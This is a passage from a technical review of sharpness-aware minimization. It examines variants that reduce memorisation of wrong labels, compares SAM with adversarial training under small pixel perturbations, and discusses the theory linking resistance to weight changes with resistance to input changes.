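The deep-network test does not separate the effects of the logit scale and the Jacobian. Each gradient element is the sum of their product over examples, so restoring its SGD value undoes changes to both. Changes to the Jacobian could therefore be responsible for most of the reduced elements. In the earlier example with one hidden unit, J-SAM made the updates for a correctly labelled example smaller when no noisy example was present.

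The lemma assumes a separate shift for each example, but the networks were trained with one shift per 128 examples, which also suggests that the effect it describes is not the main cause. Suppose the two images in the linear example are identical and share a shift. The noisy contribution dominates the gradient, so the shift lowers both outputs from −2 to −3. The clean contribution falls to 0.047, the noisy one rises to 0.953, and the net step towards the wrong label grows from 0.762 to 0.905. A shared shift can therefore speed up memorisation at this stage in a linear model. If SAM with shared shifts slows it down in deep networks, the cause is probably something the linear model lacks, and the Jacobian is the obvious candidate.

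The two findings are compatible but hard to compare directly. The set-ups differed, and Baek and colleagues measured best test accuracy, whereas Luong and colleagues measured memorisation over the whole run. Applying the shift to one factor at a time, as in L-SAM and J-SAM, and recording which elements shrink would show where the reduction comes from, but neither group did both.

### SANER: reducing the same elements further

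Luong and colleagues turned their analysis into a training method called SANER (Sharpness-Aware Noise-Explicit Reweighting). Each step adds two operations to SAM:

1. Compute the SGD gradient and the SAM gradient, as SAM already does.
2. Divide one by the other, element by element, and mark the elements with a ratio between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the marked elements of the SAM gradient by 1 − α and update the weights with the result.

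The recommended α is 0.5, which halves the marked elements. In the two-example case, the step would fall from 0.762 with SGD to 0.684 with SAM and 0.342 with SANER. The method needs no extra gradient computation and no estimate of the noise rate.

SANER raises α gradually from 0 to 0.5 over the first 50 epochs, because SAM at first reduces mainly the elements where clean examples dominate. When Luong and colleagues left out this ramp in a test on CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, accuracy on the clean training examples fell by about 15%.

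The table shows how many percentage points SANER added to SAM's best test accuracy with ResNet-18.

| Label noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Symmetric, 25% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Symmetric, 50% | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Asymmetric, 25% | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Asymmetric, 50% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Image-dependent, 25% | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Image-dependent, 50% | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| Human errors | 1.6 | 2.0 |

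On clean data, the differences between SANER and SAM are within the variation between runs, so SANER's benefit is specific to wrong labels. Its gain over SAM is often larger than SAM's gain over SGD. With 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, SAM beat SGD by 2 to 3 points in four other networks, and SANER added another 2 to 7. A larger radius does not give SAM the same benefit. With 25% noise on CIFAR-100, SANER scored 72.1% at its smallest radius, while SAM scored 71.2% at its largest.

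SANER appears to prevent much of the same memorisation as methods that correct labels. Bootstrapping, one such method, added 2.9 points to SAM on CIFAR-100 with 50% noise but only 0.5 to SANER.

Reducing the marked elements too far can lower accuracy below SAM's. With 50% noise on CIFAR-100, Luong and colleagues cut them to a quarter in WideResNet-40-2 and got 45.8% accuracy with a 25-epoch ramp and 55.8% with a 75-epoch ramp, compared with 62.6% for SAM. They acknowledge that many of the marked elements help the network learn clean examples.

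SANER's success shows that shrinking these elements helps, but it does not show that choosing these particular elements is essential. Halving the elements of a random set of the same size would test that, but Luong and colleagues do not report such a run.

### Methods that change the shift

SANER changes SAM's update but not its weight shift. Several other variants change the shift, on the grounds that wrong labels distort its direction. Clean-aware SAM (Huang, Xie and Xu, 2025) estimates which examples are correctly labelled and, according to Xu and colleagues, computes the shift mainly from those. It therefore depends on telling correctly labelled examples from mislabelled ones, which is hardest when the errors fall on ambiguous images.

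Xu and colleagues' own method, NCSAM (Noise-Compensated SAM), keeps all the examples and tries to correct the shift. After 50 epochs of ordinary training or SAM, each step runs as follows:

1. Pick some examples from the batch, favouring those for which the network's two highest logits are close together.
2. Temporarily relabel each one with the highest-scoring class other than its current label, and compute the gradient g* on these labels.
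3. Add a multiple of g* to SAM's shift, and shorten the result to length ρ if it is longer.
4. Compute the gradient at the shifted weights with the original labels, and update as in SAM.

The extra gradient means each step needs more computation than SAM's. Xu and colleagues intend g* to imitate the gradient of wrong labels, so that the method can remove its influence. The formulas do not quite match this explanation, because SAM's shift already contains the gradient of the noisy examples with a positive sign, and NCSAM adds g* with a positive sign too, which would strengthen that influence. However, if the network still classifies a mislabelled image correctly, the temporary label is the true one. For such images, g* is a clean gradient, and adding it moves the shift towards the one that correct labels would give. NCSAM may therefore work for a different reason than the one proposed.

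Its reported gains over SAM were 22 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise. With 60% image-dependent noise on CIFAR-100, it scored 64.8%, compared with 59.4% for CC, the two-stage selection method. The gains on natural label errors were smaller, at 2.4 points on Animals-10N and 0.4 on Food-101N.

However, the SAM scores in the symmetric-noise comparison come from earlier papers and are low. *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) presents F-SAM, a general variant designed to avoid raising sharpness for data outside the current batch, and includes SAM results for the same network, ResNet-18. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. The last column shows Foret and colleagues' original SAM results, which are from a different network.

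| Noise rate | SAM, listed with NCSAM | NCSAM | SAM, run with F-SAM | F-SAM | SAM, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.4 | 94.5 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 95.1 |
| 60% | 67.2 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| 80% | 76.9 | 79.6 | 31.7 | 59.4 | 77.9 |

NCSAM's scores at 20 and 60% noise are slightly below the SAM scores in the other two studies, so much of its apparent gain on CIFAR-10 may come from a weak baseline. F-SAM's 28-point gain at 80% noise is also measured against a weak baseline. SAM collapsed at its usual settings, but Foret and colleagues avoided the collapse by using a smaller radius, and their score is well above F-SAM's. When Luong and colleagues ran F-SAM on CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, it matched SAM at 61.2%, and adding SANER's reweighting raised its score to 66.3%.

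*Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) replaces the single worst shift with an average over many nearby weight settings, in which those with higher loss count for more. It reports consistent gains over SAM, including with label noise, but the method was not designed for wrong labels. Of the variants compared here, SANER has the best evidence of a benefit specific to wrong labels, because Luong and colleagues compared it with SAM under the same conditions and found almost no gain on clean data.

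## Does it protect against adversarial inputs?

SAM makes networks harder to fool with adversarial inputs, but only when the attacker's changes are very small. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest set of tests in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet using SGD, SAM or adversarial training. On the two CIFAR sets, they also tested Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

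### Accuracy under very small changes

Most of the attacks had an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 or an ℓ2 limit of 32/255. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the ℓ∞ limit allows each value to change by at most one brightness level, the smallest change the file can record. The ℓ2 limit allows a change of about 0.6 levels per value if it is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image.

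The table gives results on CIFAR-100 in per cent. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images, and robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with the ℓ2 limit.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| SGD | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 77.7 | 19.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 78.8 | 20.2 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 78.7 | 22.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
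| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8 | 30.1 |

At ρ = 0.4, SAM more than doubles SGD's robust accuracy and raises clean accuracy by 2.2 points. Zhang and colleagues first compare SAM with Adam, which makes the gain in robust accuracy look larger, from 3.4% to 25.4%. Eight of those 22 points are the difference between Adam and SGD.

SAM's robust accuracy keeps rising up to ρ = 0.5, ten times the default that Foret and colleagues recommended for clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, SGD reaches 94.5% clean and 31.7% robust accuracy. SAM at ρ = 0.1 reaches 95.4% clean and 43.6% robust accuracy. At ρ = 0.5, its robust accuracy rises to 58.4%, but its clean accuracy is 94.5%, no better than SGD's. The smallest ρ tested was 0.1, so SAM at its default of 0.05 would probably give less protection than it does in these results.

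The gains were smaller on some other data and networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 2.5% to 10.3%. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 39.6% to 42.0% for a wider residual network and from 21.3% to 24.2% for a vision transformer, compared with a gain of 11.9 points for the 18-layer network in the same table. The figures for the 18-layer network match those for ρ = 0.1, so a larger radius might have helped the other two more.

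In 2026, Wang and colleagues trained networks with SAM at ρ = 0.4 and attacked them with PGD at the same limits. The original study does not give the attack's step size, which affects PGD's strength, so they took it from the published code. The table compares the robust accuracies.

| Data and limit | Original study | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 56.4 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 32/255 | 58.6 | 64.3 |
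| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 32/255 | 31.8 | 36.3 |

The ℓ∞ results agree to within about 2 points, but the ℓ2 scores are 5 to 6 points higher in the later run. An earlier workshop version of the original study, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), gives 36.2% for the last row, almost the same as the later run. The original study may therefore have used a stronger ℓ2 attack than the workshop version. Wang and colleagues did not attack a network trained with SGD, so their run confirms SAM's robust accuracy but not its advantage over SGD.

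### Comparison with adversarial training

Researchers commonly run adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 or an ℓ2 limit of 128/255. These are much larger than the limits in the tests above, and training against large input changes lowers clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried smaller training limits on CIFAR-100. The table gives their results under the same AutoAttack test as before.

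| Limit during adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 16/255 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| ℓ2, 32/255 | 72.5 | 57.2 |
| ℓ2, 128/255 | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 72.1 | 58.6 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 58.3 | 52.4 |

Adversarial training at 1/255 is a fairer comparison for SAM than adversarial training at 8/255. It reaches 58.6% robust accuracy, more than twice the 25.4% of SAM at ρ = 0.4, and its clean accuracy is 72.1%, only 6.6 points lower. The mildest ℓ2 adversarial training loses 2.2 points of clean accuracy relative to SGD and gains 46.5 points of robust accuracy. SAM at ρ = 0.5 achieves about 40% of that gain. SAM at ρ = 0.4 looks like a more reasonable compromise next to adversarial training at 8/255, which has 20 points less clean accuracy and 27 points more robust accuracy.

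Zhang and colleagues suggest SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy is the priority. SAM is the only method here that improves robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. But anyone who expects an attack would probably accept losing 3.5 points on clean images, relative to SAM at ρ = 0.5, to gain 28 points under attack. In the workshop version, Wei and colleagues treat adversarial training as an upper bound and acknowledge that SAM falls far short of it.

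SAM also needs much less computation than adversarial training with a ten-step attack, which takes about ten times as much as ordinary training. However, adversarial training with a single attack step is faster and needs about as much computation as SAM.

### Larger changes

An attacker can change pixels by more than one brightness level, since even a change of eight levels is faint. SAM's advantage over ordinary training, in percentage points, shrinks quickly as the limit on pixel changes grows. In Wei and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, raising the ℓ∞ limit from 1/255 to 2/255 cut SAM's robust accuracy under PGD from 28.3% to 6.5%. Accuracy fell from 13.6% to 1.7% with ordinary training, and from 60.4% to 46.6% with adversarial training at 1/255.

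Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested perturbations up to the usual limit of 8/255. They trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.3 and an 18-layer network on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with ρ = 0.1. They used a targeted 100-step PGD attack, which pushed each image towards a chosen wrong class. Reaching a chosen class is harder than reaching any wrong class, which helps explain why the accuracies at 1/255 are higher than in the earlier studies.

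| Data and ℓ∞ limit | SGD | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 66.5 | 79.1 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 3/255 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 83.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 5/255 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 61.6 |
| SVHN, 3/255 | 47.7 | 64.0 | – |
| SVHN, 5/255 | 17.5 | 29.4 | 82.1 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 63.2 |

On CIFAR-10, SAM's 13-point lead over SGD at 1/255 is gone by 5/255. On SVHN, SAM is still 4 points ahead at 8/255, but this is negligible compared with adversarial training's 55-point lead over SAM. By interpolation between the SVHN results, the SAM network is about as accurate at 5/255 as the SGD network would be at 4.2/255, and at 8/255 as the SGD network would be at 7/255. SAM therefore lets the network tolerate perturbations roughly one brightness level larger.

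To find out why the successful attacks worked, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks for each attacked one, in the same way but from different random starting weights. They then checked whether the altered image changed the average prediction of those four. If it hardly did, the attack had exploited a quirk of the original network. At 1/255 on CIFAR-10, about 51% of successful attacks on the SGD network were of this kind, compared with 9% for SAM. These attacks succeeded on roughly 17% of test images with SGD and 2% with SAM, a difference large enough to account for SAM's whole lead.

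At 8/255, almost every successful attack also affected the other networks, so removing quirks no longer helped. This counts against the theory that SAM makes networks rely on more robust features. It is also consistent with *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026), which showed theoretically that flatness implies robustness close to an input but not further away.

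### Could masked gradients explain the gain?

Gradient attacks work only if the gradient shows which changes to the image will raise the loss. In some networks the gradient is almost zero or points in unhelpful directions, so these attacks fail even though adversarial inputs exist nearby. This problem, called gradient masking, has made many defences look stronger than they were. SAM flattens the loss with respect to the weights, so it might also hide useful gradients from the attacker.

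Zhang and colleagues used several kinds of attack. FGSM takes a single gradient step, StAdv moves parts of the image slightly instead of changing their brightness, and Pixle rearranges pixels without using gradients. The table compares SGD with SAM at ρ = 0.4.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 30.9 | 41.8 |
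| PGD, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 37.9 | 56.4 | 13.3 | 29.5 |
| PGD, ℓ2 32/255 | 41.5 | 58.6 | 17.0 | 31.8 |
| FAB, ℓ2 32/255 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 16.9 | 30.0 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 32/255 | 31.7 | 51.8 | 11.4 | 25.4 |
| StAdv | 35.2 | 54.9 | 14.5 | 29.4 |
| Pixle | 10.0 | 14.3 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

SAM's lead largely survives AutoAttack, a stronger and more varied attack than PGD alone, which suggests that the lead does not come mainly from gradient masking. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack and two versions of PGD. One of these versions uses a loss that does not depend on the overall size of the logits, which matters because SAM tends to shrink a network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, SAM leads by 20 points under AutoAttack and 17 under PGD with the same perturbation limit. On CIFAR-100, the leads are 14 and 15 points.

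Another sign of masking is that extra attack steps do not help, but they do help against SAM. On CIFAR-10, the SAM network's accuracy is 13 points lower under ten-step PGD than under FGSM. The drop is larger for SGD, at 25 points, but perhaps only because the loss of a SAM-trained network changes more evenly with the image, so one step already does much of the damage. The 100-step attack on CIFAR-10 at 5/255 also fooled the SAM network on almost every image, which would be unlikely if the network's gradients were useless to an attacker.

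Pixle can change individual pixels by far more than 1/255, so the low accuracies under Pixle are not evidence of masking. A separate score for Square Attack would test for masking more directly, but Zhang and colleagues report only AutoAttack's combined result. On balance, masking is unlikely to explain the gain at small perturbation limits.

### Inconsistencies in the published figures

Zhang and colleagues give two values for SAM's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.3, 47.8% in their main table and 57.8% in a table of SAM variants. The lower value is almost certainly right, because it is close to the results for ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.4, and the higher one would mean that AutoAttack was weaker than ten-step PGD, which left 53.5% of images correctly classified. The other scores in the two rows are identical, so the discrepancy looks like a mistyped digit.

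The mistake changes how SAM compares with ESAM, a faster version of it. With the higher value, SAM at ρ = 0.3 appears to beat ESAM by almost 5 points, but with the lower value, ESAM leads by 53.1% to 47.8%. ASAM scored 39.9% at the same radius, but its radius is not comparable with SAM's because ASAM shifts large weights further than small ones. At ρ = 0.5, ASAM had 44.2% robust accuracy and the highest clean accuracy in the table, 95.7%.

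The study also has smaller discrepancies. Adversarial training at 8/255 scores 79.5% on CIFAR-10 in two tables and 81.4% in another. The table of network types gives a limit of 1/255 in its caption, but its results for the 18-layer network match those reported elsewhere for the ℓ2 limit of 32/255. For adversarial training at 1/255 on CIFAR-100, the text gives a 3.8-point loss of clean accuracy, which matches the workshop version, but the newer table implies 4.4 points. None of these discrepancies changes the main result, but differences of one or two points in this study deserve little weight.

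### Segmentation and text

Zhang and colleagues found that SAM gave only small gains in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. On the VOC2012 data set, SAM with ρ = 0.05 raised the score from 66.9 to 68.6 on unaltered images and from 37.7 to 40.4 under PGD with a limit of 1/255. Most of the improvement under attack may therefore come from generally better segmentation. Adversarial training at 1/255 scored 50.2 under the same attack but only 50.8 on unaltered images. On a smaller set of outdoor scenes, SAM's best gain under this attack was 1.4 points.

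They also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and attacked it by replacing words in the reviews. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. PSO and IGA are methods of searching for damaging replacements.

| Training method | Accuracy | PSO success rate | IGA success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (AdamW) | 84.4 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
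| SAM | 84.6 | 17.1 | 74.5 |
| Adversarial training with PSO examples | 83.8 | 16.9 | 86.8 |
| Adversarial training with IGA examples | 84.0 | 22.1 | 71.7 |

SAM reduced the success rate of both attacks, PSO and IGA, though one of them still succeeded three times out of four. Adversarial training mainly helped against the attack that had supplied its examples, and training on PSO examples made IGA more successful. These results make SAM look better relative to adversarial training than it did on images, but the adversarial training here was a weak form that added ready-made examples to the training set.

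### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

CIFAR-10-C tests accuracy on images changed without an attacker, by adding noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test set. Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over nine corruptions of medium severity and got 34.9% for standard training with SGD, 32.6% for SAM with ρ = 0.3, 36.7% for ASAM and 36.3% for ESAM. They describe SAM's performance as similar to that of standard training, but its accuracy was 2.3 points lower. Adversarial training scored 15.7% with the ℓ∞ limit and 23.1% with the ℓ2 limit.

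The table is weak evidence either way. All of its scores are surprisingly low, since ordinarily trained networks usually classify around 70% of CIFAR-10-C images correctly. The researchers used only 1,000 images per corruption, so a difference of two points could be partly due to chance.

SAM does slightly better than SGD on more natural changes to the images. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) compares 50-layer networks trained on ImageNet. Switching from SGD to SAM raises accuracy from 20.0% to 20.8% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects, and from 20.6% to 22.1% on a set of sketches. Accuracy on the ordinary test images also rises, from 76.7% to 77.5%. The gains on unfamiliar images are about as small, so they may only reflect a somewhat better network overall.

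Wang and colleagues trained networks on one kind of image and tested them on others, and SAM's gains were again small. Average accuracy rose by 0.9 points on PACS, a data set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and by 1.9 points on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections. The VLCS gain came entirely from one of the four scores, which rose by almost 9 points while the other three fell slightly.

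Pruned networks, which have had most of their weights removed to save computation, tend to perform poorly on corrupted images. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, argue that pruning also makes SAM's shift too weak, because a fixed radius applies to fewer weights. They increase ρ as they remove weights, to about 3.2 times its original value when 90% are gone, and report better accuracy on corrupted images than existing pruning methods. Their main baselines already used ASAM, so the comparison does not show how much a sharpness-aware method adds to SGD.

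### Shifting weights during adversarial training

SAM can also be combined with adversarial training. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) did this a few months before SAM itself appeared. The aim was to reduce robust overfitting, where late in adversarial training the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images rises (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*). In one of the 2020 paper's CIFAR-10 runs, robust accuracy after 200 epochs was 84% on the training images and 43% on the test images.

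Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) minimises the loss under the worst combination of image changes and a shared weight shift:

minimise over w: max over ε of { average over i of max { ℓ(w + ε, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r } }

The shift ε is limited separately in each layer, to a fraction γ of that layer's weight norm, usually 0.5% or 1%. A fixed distance would be arbitrary, because multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves its outputs unchanged. Each training step runs as follows:

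1. Attack every image in the batch with ten steps of PGD.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, and shift each layer along it by the permitted amount.
3. Update the original weights with the gradient at the shifted weights, as in SAM, but on the attacked images.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds only about 8% to the training time, because adversarial training already needs about eleven gradient computations per step and AWP adds one. As with SAM, a more thorough search for the worst weight shift made almost no difference, and random shifts of the same size did not help.

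The table gives best and final robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Data | Adversarial training, best | Adversarial training, final | With AWP, best | With AWP, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8 | 44.4 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.2 | 20.8 | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| SVHN | 53.4 | 44.5 | 59.1 | 55.9 |

AWP raises final accuracy by 9 to 11 points but best accuracy by only 3 to 6. As with SAM and wrong labels, much of the gain in final accuracy comes from preventing a decline late in training, so early stopping would recover a large part of it. AWP still beats early stopping, whereas Wu, Xia and Wang found that weight penalties, Mixup and masking out parts of the images did not.

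The gains in best accuracy persist under stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, AWP raised the accuracy of five kinds of adversarial training by 0.5 to 3.1 points on CIFAR-10. It also helped against an attack that does not use the network's gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains.

Zhang and colleagues compared AWP with SAM on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack with their small ℓ2 limit.

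| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| AWP, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.8 |
| AWP, ℓ2 128/255 | 89.7 | 86.3 |

In this test, weight shifts add 20 points of robust accuracy to ordinary training but only 0.6 to 1.5 points to adversarial training. One reason is that adversarially trained networks already classify almost as many attacked images correctly as unaltered ones, so they have little left to gain. At 8/255, however, SAM alone gives almost no protection on CIFAR-10, while adding weight shifts to adversarial training gives a worthwhile improvement.

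The combination can take even less compute with one-step attacks. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021) combines SAM with fast adversarial training on ImageNet, with image changes limited to 2/255. A single backward pass supplies the gradients for both the image changes and the weight shift.

Large weight shifts can reduce robust accuracy. In Wu, Xia and Wang's experiments, raising the shift size γ to 2% produced the flattest loss and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but it lowered robust accuracy on both sets. Yu, Han and colleagues found the same decline with large shifts in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022). They suggest that the network then has to use some of its capacity to resist weight changes, which leaves less for resisting image changes.

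## Why should resistance to weight changes carry over to input changes?

To explain why SAM helps against altered images, Zhang and colleagues start from a single linear layer, which turns an input x into Wx. Changing the input by δ gives W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ, and changing the weights by Δ gives (W + Δ)x = Wx + Δx. In both cases the next layer receives Wx plus an error. They argue that if the later layers tolerate the errors from SAM's weight shifts, they should also tolerate the errors from an attack.

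However, the two errors can differ in size and direction. A weight shift of length ρ can move the layer's output by ρ‖x‖ in any direction. An input change of length ε moves it by at most ε‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, and it may not reach every direction. How much of the resistance carries over therefore depends on the size of the weights. (Here Δ is the weight shift, and ε is the limit on the input change.)

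### Exact worst cases in a linear model

The difference is clearest in a linear model with a single output ⟨w, x⟩ and the squared loss ½r², where the residual r is the label minus the output. A weight shift Δ changes the residual by ⟨Δ, x⟩, which cannot exceed ρ‖x‖ in size and reaches that value when Δ is parallel to x. An input change δ changes it by ⟨w, δ⟩, which cannot exceed ε‖w‖. In the worst case the change adds to the existing error, so the highest losses are:

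- weights shifted: ½(|r| + ρ‖x‖)²
- input changed: ½(|r| + ε‖w‖)²

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved the input formula, and swapping the roles of w and x gives the weight formula. Only the input formula contains the weight norm. Multiplied out, it is

½r² + ε|r|‖w‖ + ½ε²‖w‖²

The last term is the ridge regression penalty. The matching term in the weight formula, ½ρ²‖x‖², stays constant during training. 1-SAM therefore adds only ρ‖x‖·|r| to the squared loss, which penalises the size of the error and not the weights.

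Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 0) with label 1. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) both fit it perfectly. The table gives their worst losses for ρ = ε = 0.1.

| Weights | Weight norm | Worst loss, weights shifted | Worst loss, input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| (1, 5) | 5.10 | 0.005 | 0.130 |

The SAM objective is the same for both solutions, although an attacker can do 26 times as much damage to the second. This is still true when all examples share the same shift, because in a linear model a shared shift Δ changes the output on example i by ⟨Δ, xᵢ⟩, which doesn't depend on w. The SAM objective therefore has the same value for any two weight vectors that give the same outputs on the training set. The adversarial training objective can differ between such vectors, and Ribeiro and colleagues proved that with a small enough ε, adversarial training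 selects the solution with the smallest norm among those that fit the training data.

The relevant norm depends on the attack. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every input value by up to ε, so ‖w‖ in the formula becomes ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. This sum can be large when the input has hundreds of pixels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%.

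### The logistic counterparts

For a classifier with labels t = ±1 and margin z = t⟨w, x⟩, the worst logistic losses are:

- weights shifted: log(1 + e^(−z + ρ‖x‖))
- input changed: log(1 + e^(−z + ε‖w‖))

The same constant, ρ‖x‖, produced 1-SAM's reweighting effect in the linear model. As with squared loss, the weight norm appears only when the input changes.

A linear classifier can become more resistant to weight shifts without becoming more resistant to input changes, because the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows. For example, suppose an input with ‖x‖ = 5 has margin z = 1 under weights with ‖w‖ = 2. A weight shift with ρ = 0.3 lowers the margin to −0.5 and an input change with ε = 0.6 lowers it to −0.2, so either one causes a mistake. Multiplying all the weights by 10 raises the margin to 10. The same weight shift then lowers it only to 8.5, but the same input change lowers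 it by 12, to −2, and still causes a mistake. The scaling helps against weight shifts because it raises the margin. It doesn't help against input changes because resistance to those depends on the input's distance from the decision boundary, z/‖w‖, which stays the same.

Adversarial training can even reduce resistance to weight changes, according to the title of *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021). A likely reason is that attacks push the margins of correctly classified examples towards zero, where the logistic loss tends to curve more sharply with respect to the weights. This curvature is σ(z)(1 − σ(z))‖x‖², where z is the logit. If a margin falls from 3 to 1, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) rises from 0.045 to 0.197. Logistic regression therefore gives little support to the idea that resistance to weight changes and resistance to input changes go together.

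### From first-layer weights to inputs

In a deeper network there is a closer link, which Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derived from the fact that the first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix W₁. Let u be the derivative of the network's output f with respect to W₁x. Then:

1. The gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀu, and its length is at most ‖W₁‖‖u‖.
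2. The gradient with respect to W₁ is uxᵀ, and its length is exactly ‖u‖‖x‖.
3. Replacing ‖u‖ in the first line with its value from the second gives

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) · ‖∇_{W₁}f‖

If small changes to the first-layer weights W₁ hardly affect the output, then small changes to the input x hardly affect it either, provided W₁ is not too large and x is not too small. Ma and Ying use this to bound the input gradient by the flatness of the solution.

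The first-layer norm is the conversion factor because the network cannot tell an input change from a suitable change in W₁. Adding

Δ = W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖²

to W₁ changes the first layer's output by Δx = W₁δ, exactly as adding δ to the input does. The length of this weight change is ‖W₁δ‖/‖x‖, which is at most ‖W₁‖‖δ‖/‖x‖. If W₁ is large, even a slight input change corresponds to a long weight change, possibly longer than any that SAM tried. For a given example, the weight shifts of length up to ρ therefore include the equivalent of every input change of length up to ρ‖x‖/‖W₁‖.

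In the linear model, u = 1 and W₁ is w, so the first-layer gradient always has length ‖x‖ and the bound becomes ‖∇ₓf‖ = ‖w‖. SAM cannot reduce the gradient with respect to the weights, so only a smaller ‖w‖ would lower the input gradient. With a second layer, u depends on the weights. In the network f = ⟨v, Wx⟩ that Baek and colleagues analysed, u is the vector of last-layer weights v, which SAM pulls towards zero. SAM can therefore lower this network's input gradient, as long as W does not grow enough to offset the smaller v.

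### How far the link holds

Ma and Ying compared the weight and input gradients of networks they trained with SGD at different learning rates and batch sizes. Solutions with small weight gradients also had small input gradients, both for a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence for a link in practice, though none of the networks was trained with SAM.

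A small first-layer gradient is not enough to make a ReLU network resist input changes, because rescaling neighbouring layers can shrink that gradient without changing the outputs. If W₁ is made ten times larger and the next layer ten times smaller, the first-layer gradient becomes ten times smaller and the bound stays the same. The network is then less sensitive to changes in W₁ but just as vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

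Ma and Ying argue that SGD avoids such unbalanced solutions because it roughly preserves the relative sizes of neighbouring layers. In their fully connected network, ‖W₁‖ rose from 1.03 at the start of training to 2.01 after 10,000 steps and 2.27 after 50,000, by which point it had almost stopped growing.

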